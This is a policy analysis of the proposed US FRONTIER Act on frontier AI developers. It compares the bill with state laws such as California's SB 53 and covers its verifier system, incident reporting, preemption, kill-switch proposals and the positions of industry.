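The six sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July without calling it light touch. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Trahan promised "commonsense transparency and independent oversight" for the largest developers. Representative Scott Franklin praised the bill's "targeted approach", and Representative Scott Peters also called it targeted. That description fits the bill's duties, which apply only to developers of models above 10^26 operations and increase with company size.

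The state laws measure a developer's size by the previous year's revenue. The July text of the FRONTIER Act uses both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending. The table applies both approaches to four invented companies, each of which has trained a model above 10^26 operations.

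| Company | Under the California, New York and Illinois laws | Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $600 million last year and $1 billion over three years; AI spending of $700 million | Large, so it must publish a framework and, from 2028, have a yearly audit in Illinois | Below the large tier, so it must only publish transparency reports and report incidents |
| Revenue of $200 million last year and $300 million over three years; AI spending of $2 billion | Below the revenue threshold, so it has at most the lighter duties | Large, so it must publish a framework and have a yearly audit |
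| Revenue of $8 billion last year and $12 billion over three years; AI spending of $30 billion | Large | Very large, so it must also hire a licensed verifier |
| No revenue; AI spending of $3 billion | Below the revenue threshold | Below the large tier |

If the state laws were preempted, the first company would be better off than it is now and the second worse off. The bill only partly adopts the idea of regulating companies by their spending, since the fourth company, a lab that has raised billions but sells nothing, has the same light duties as before. The bill also lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise its compute and dollar thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the bill to smaller models if they became dangerous.

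For the companies it covers, the July text would be stricter than SB 53 in several ways. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a vague framework would no longer satisfy the law. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, so publishing a framework a month late could cost about $30 million. Smaller frontier developers, which SB 53 exempts from fines, would also be subject to them.

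The bill gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which includes loss of control of a model even if nobody is hurt. It would very probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which California's emergency office thought was outside SB 53. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said the July incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, the report would go confidentially to the Under Secretary and to any state attorney general who had signed up to receive them. Congress would get yearly figures with the names removed. The public would learn of an attack if the victim or the developer chose to announce it, much as happened in July.

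#### Licensed verifiers

The most unusual part of the bill concerns the very largest developers. Each would have to hire a federally licensed verifier and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The process would work like this:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends a report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, with any corrections it recommends.
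2. The company has 14 days to tell the verifier what it will do about them.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of getting the report, the company sends the Under Secretary a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the report.
5. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk at any point, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend work on the model.

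The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argued that the system uses the industry's specialists and leaves the Commerce Department to set licensing criteria and step in only in an emergency. Fathom, which backed a similar scheme in California, said the bill sets "one public standard" without freezing a testing method into law. Verifiers would have a reason to be strict, because they could lose their licence if a model they had approved turned out to be unsafe, unless they had warned the company. But the company would still choose and pay its verifier, and people hurt in a catastrophe could sue a licensed verifier only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

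The standard weighs a model's likely benefits against its catastrophic risk, which makes it looser than it sounds. A hypothetical model that brings benefits of $20 billion a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion disaster would pass, because its average loss is $1 billion a year. A model with a tenth of that risk but only $50 million in yearly benefits would fail, because its average loss is $100 million. Nobody can estimate the real numbers with any confidence, but a test of this kind allows the most profitable models to be the most dangerous.

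It is also weakly enforced. The bill fines a company for refusing to hire a verifier, denying it access or failing to answer its report, but not for rejecting its recommendations. Unless the Under Secretary's rules filled that gap, a company that rejected them would face bad publicity, and an emergency order if the danger was imminent. The order is backed by fines of up to $10 million a day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations.

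*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* questions whether the government could carry out the bill. The text gives grounds for doubt because it creates the Under Secretary in a one-sentence definition, gives the office six months to write three sets of rules, and provides no budget beyond fees for a company register. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Commerce Department's existing AI centre, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

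### What the July text would displace

Section 9 of the bill bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, or incident reporting. In July the office of Rep. Lori Trahan named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause was aimed at.

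AB 2013 and SB 942 were no longer on the list, and both would probably survive because the clause covers disclosure about training only where it relates to catastrophic risk. States would also keep generally applicable laws, rules on how businesses and people use AI, protections for children, and rules on their own AI purchases. Colorado's new law and most of Connecticut's SB 5 would therefore survive, although Connecticut's rules for frontier developers might not.

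The word "new" makes the clause ambiguous, and only a court could settle its meaning. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reads it as stopping states from passing new laws, which would leave SB 53 standing because it has been in force since January. But the clause also contains the word "enforce", and the sponsors plainly meant to reach existing laws. "New" could also mean "additional to the federal duties". Illinois might then be able to keep enforcing its audit requirement, which the bill copies very closely, while California's tougher proposals would fall.

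The bill's duties apply only to developers of frontier models, but its ban on state law protects anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. A developer whose model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train would have no federal duties under the bill, and no state could make it disclose how it manages catastrophic risk. For the small but dangerous models that worried Newsom in 2024, the bill would block state rules without adding federal ones, as the moratorium would have.

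Some stricter state rules might not be preempted. A state law banning the release of a model with an unreasonable risk doesn't require a disclosure, an audit or an incident report, so the text of Section 9 doesn't clearly bar it. The same goes for the emergency shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November. But Section 9 clearly covers his plan for mandatory outside testing. It doesn't seem to cover state whistleblower rules, which helps employees because the July bill, unlike the June draft, has none of its own.

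The July text of the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so its preemption of state law would last until Congress changed it. The three-year limit that press accounts often give comes from the June draft. Keith reported that Fiefia criticised a three-year limit at the December panel, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI."

The July bill would still leave the largest companies with more regulation than they had in December 2026. They would no longer face three overlapping state regimes, but they would face licensed verifiers, binding minimum standards and a federal power to stop their work. Mid-sized developers like the first in the table could face less regulation. Each time a state passes a tougher law, the bill compares less favorably with existing law, because a federal ceiling would displace the new law too. Americans for Responsible Innovation judged the July version better than the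 June one but asked for further changes in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

### The change from ceiling to floor

On 19 November 2026, just over two weeks after Democrats won both houses of Congress, Trahan published a summary of a rewritten bill that replaces the July clause with what she calls "floor preemption". State laws that protect people more than the federal act would remain in force, and the act would override weaker ones.

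A federal floor displaces only state duties that the federal law matches or exceeds, so if it works as intended, it can't reduce a company's total duties. California could adopt Newsom's testing rules and Illinois could keep its audits. But companies would lose the uniformity that preemption was supposed to give them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal floor with state rules on top increases the total burden and lets the strictest state set the national standard.

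The hardest question for the drafters is what "more protective" means. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report incidents, which is weaker than the 72 hours in the federal July duties. But it also protects whistleblowers, which the July duties do not, and its revenue test covers some companies that the federal test leaves out. A court comparing whole laws would have to weigh these differences against each other and could strike down a good rule along with a weak one. Comparing the laws provision by provision would preserve more state rules, but companies would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules. Trahan's summary could not settle the question without statutory text, which her office had not released by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast.

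Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped in September for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. The bill was still in committee in early December. Keith reported that at the panel on 1 December, neither Fiefia nor Butler expected a comprehensive federal law within a year, while Schruers, of the trade group CCIA, expected some movement.

The new Congress will be more open to a floor. Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. But most bills need 60 votes to get past a Senate filibuster, and President Trump, who called for preemption in his framework, could veto a floor bill. Such a bill would need Republican support that it may not get, and a ceiling bill would need Democrats to vote against their own state governments.

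### Shutdown, testing and audits before release

Other members of Congress have proposed duties closer to those in SB 1047 than to those in SB 53. The AI Kill Switch Act, also from July 2026, would require certain developers to be able to shut down covered systems, according to Benedetto and Lewis (2026). SB 1047 had a similar rule. CSIS, whose research ended in June, found that none of the newer state bills it examined in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York had kept it. Within months of the break-in, both members of Congress and Newsom returned to the idea of a shutdown requirement.

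A kill-switch law is about as narrow as a frontier bill can be because it covers a single capability, but it isn't necessarily light-touch. A company either has that capability or lacks it, and a company that has published its model's weights can't recall them. Such a law also does less than the FRONTIER Act to prevent a disaster, because a shutdown helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and a shutdown rule alone doesn't require anyone to look for problems.

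A year earlier, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described it as requiring developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme before selling them. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would use private verifiers throughout instead of government testers before release, and would let the government intervene only in an emergency.

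Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published an outline on 7 October 2026. She wrote that covered models "should not be released until they have undergone an independent audit" showing that they meet its safeguards and standards. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would write the standards. The outline also covers children's safety, worker training and the use of AI in important decisions about people.

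The Cato Institute pointed out that a later passage on audits in Cantwell's outline doesn't list them as a condition of release, and it worried that the outline could lead to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves drugs. Read literally, her sentence about release does describe an approval system, even if private auditors do part of the approving. She didn't specify whether her law would preempt the states, which Cato considered a flaw because states could then add rules of their own. Democrats are about to control the Senate, so the outline matters more than it did in October, though it is still a list of principles without legislative text.

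### The $600 billion estimate

CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion, of which $561 billion is extra tax revenue, is the best-known number in this debate. The argument behind it has four steps:

1. State AI laws make businesses slower to adopt AI.
2. Faster adoption would raise productivity, and with it the country's output.
3. The Treasury would collect part of the extra output in taxes.
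4. Preemption would remove the laws that cause the delay.

The third step is sound, and it shows how large an economic effect the first two steps would have to establish. The federal government collects roughly 17 cents in tax for every dollar of national output. To raise another $561 billion, the economy would have to produce about $3.3 trillion more over ten years, which is close to 1% of total output over that period. That is a very large effect to attribute to state AI laws, many of which had only just taken effect or had not yet done so when CCIA published the estimate in November 2025.

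CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. These totals don't measure how much any of the laws slowed businesses down. A frontier law such as SB 53 is especially unlikely to slow many businesses, because it puts duties on a handful of developers and none on the millions of firms that might adopt their products.

The fourth step fails for the FRONTIER Act, the bill now before Congress. If state laws slow adoption, they probably do so through rules on using AI in hiring, lending or health care, which the Act leaves in place. The estimate was an argument for something like the moratorium, but it offers almost no support for Section 9 and none for a floor.

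Schruers made a better argument at the December panel, that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Laws that contradict each other are a good reason for a national rule, but his example comes from online child safety, which the July bill expressly leaves to the states. The conflicts among the frontier laws are smaller, mostly different deadlines and forms, and a company can comply with all of them by meeting the strictest.

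### How the labs' positions changed

According to CSIS, OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023. In 2024 and 2025, it urged California to defer to federal regulation or to voluntary federal agreements. On 9 September 2026, seven weeks after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, the company called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

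OpenAI had preferred federal rules all along, but it changed its view on whether they should be binding. The timing suggests that the break-in was a major reason. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because states were passing new laws and a national statute with a ceiling would have replaced them. A company can call for national rules without committing to either a ceiling or a floor, and that choice would decide whether it ended up with more regulation or less.

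Anthropic changed its position earlier. Its 2025 model transparency proposal was one of the two lightest that CSIS compared, and CSIS was surprised that it had no security measures. Amodei called for mandatory testing a month before the break-in, so Anthropic's experience with Mythos in the spring is more likely than the break-in to have caused the change.

In September, Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, told Saxena's audience that both the large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure, transparency and third-party audits. The voluntary White House accord later that month also included an outside auditor.

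Agreement on audits has not led to agreement on preempting state law. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the July bill, even though that version set a ceiling on state rules. Butler wants Congress to match the strongest state protections nationally, which would leave little for preemption to remove. Schruers told the panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective and that the real question was whether the country had a harmonised approach. Only a federal law as strict as the strictest state law would satisfy both men, and the companies Schruers represents have opposed most of the state laws it would have to match.
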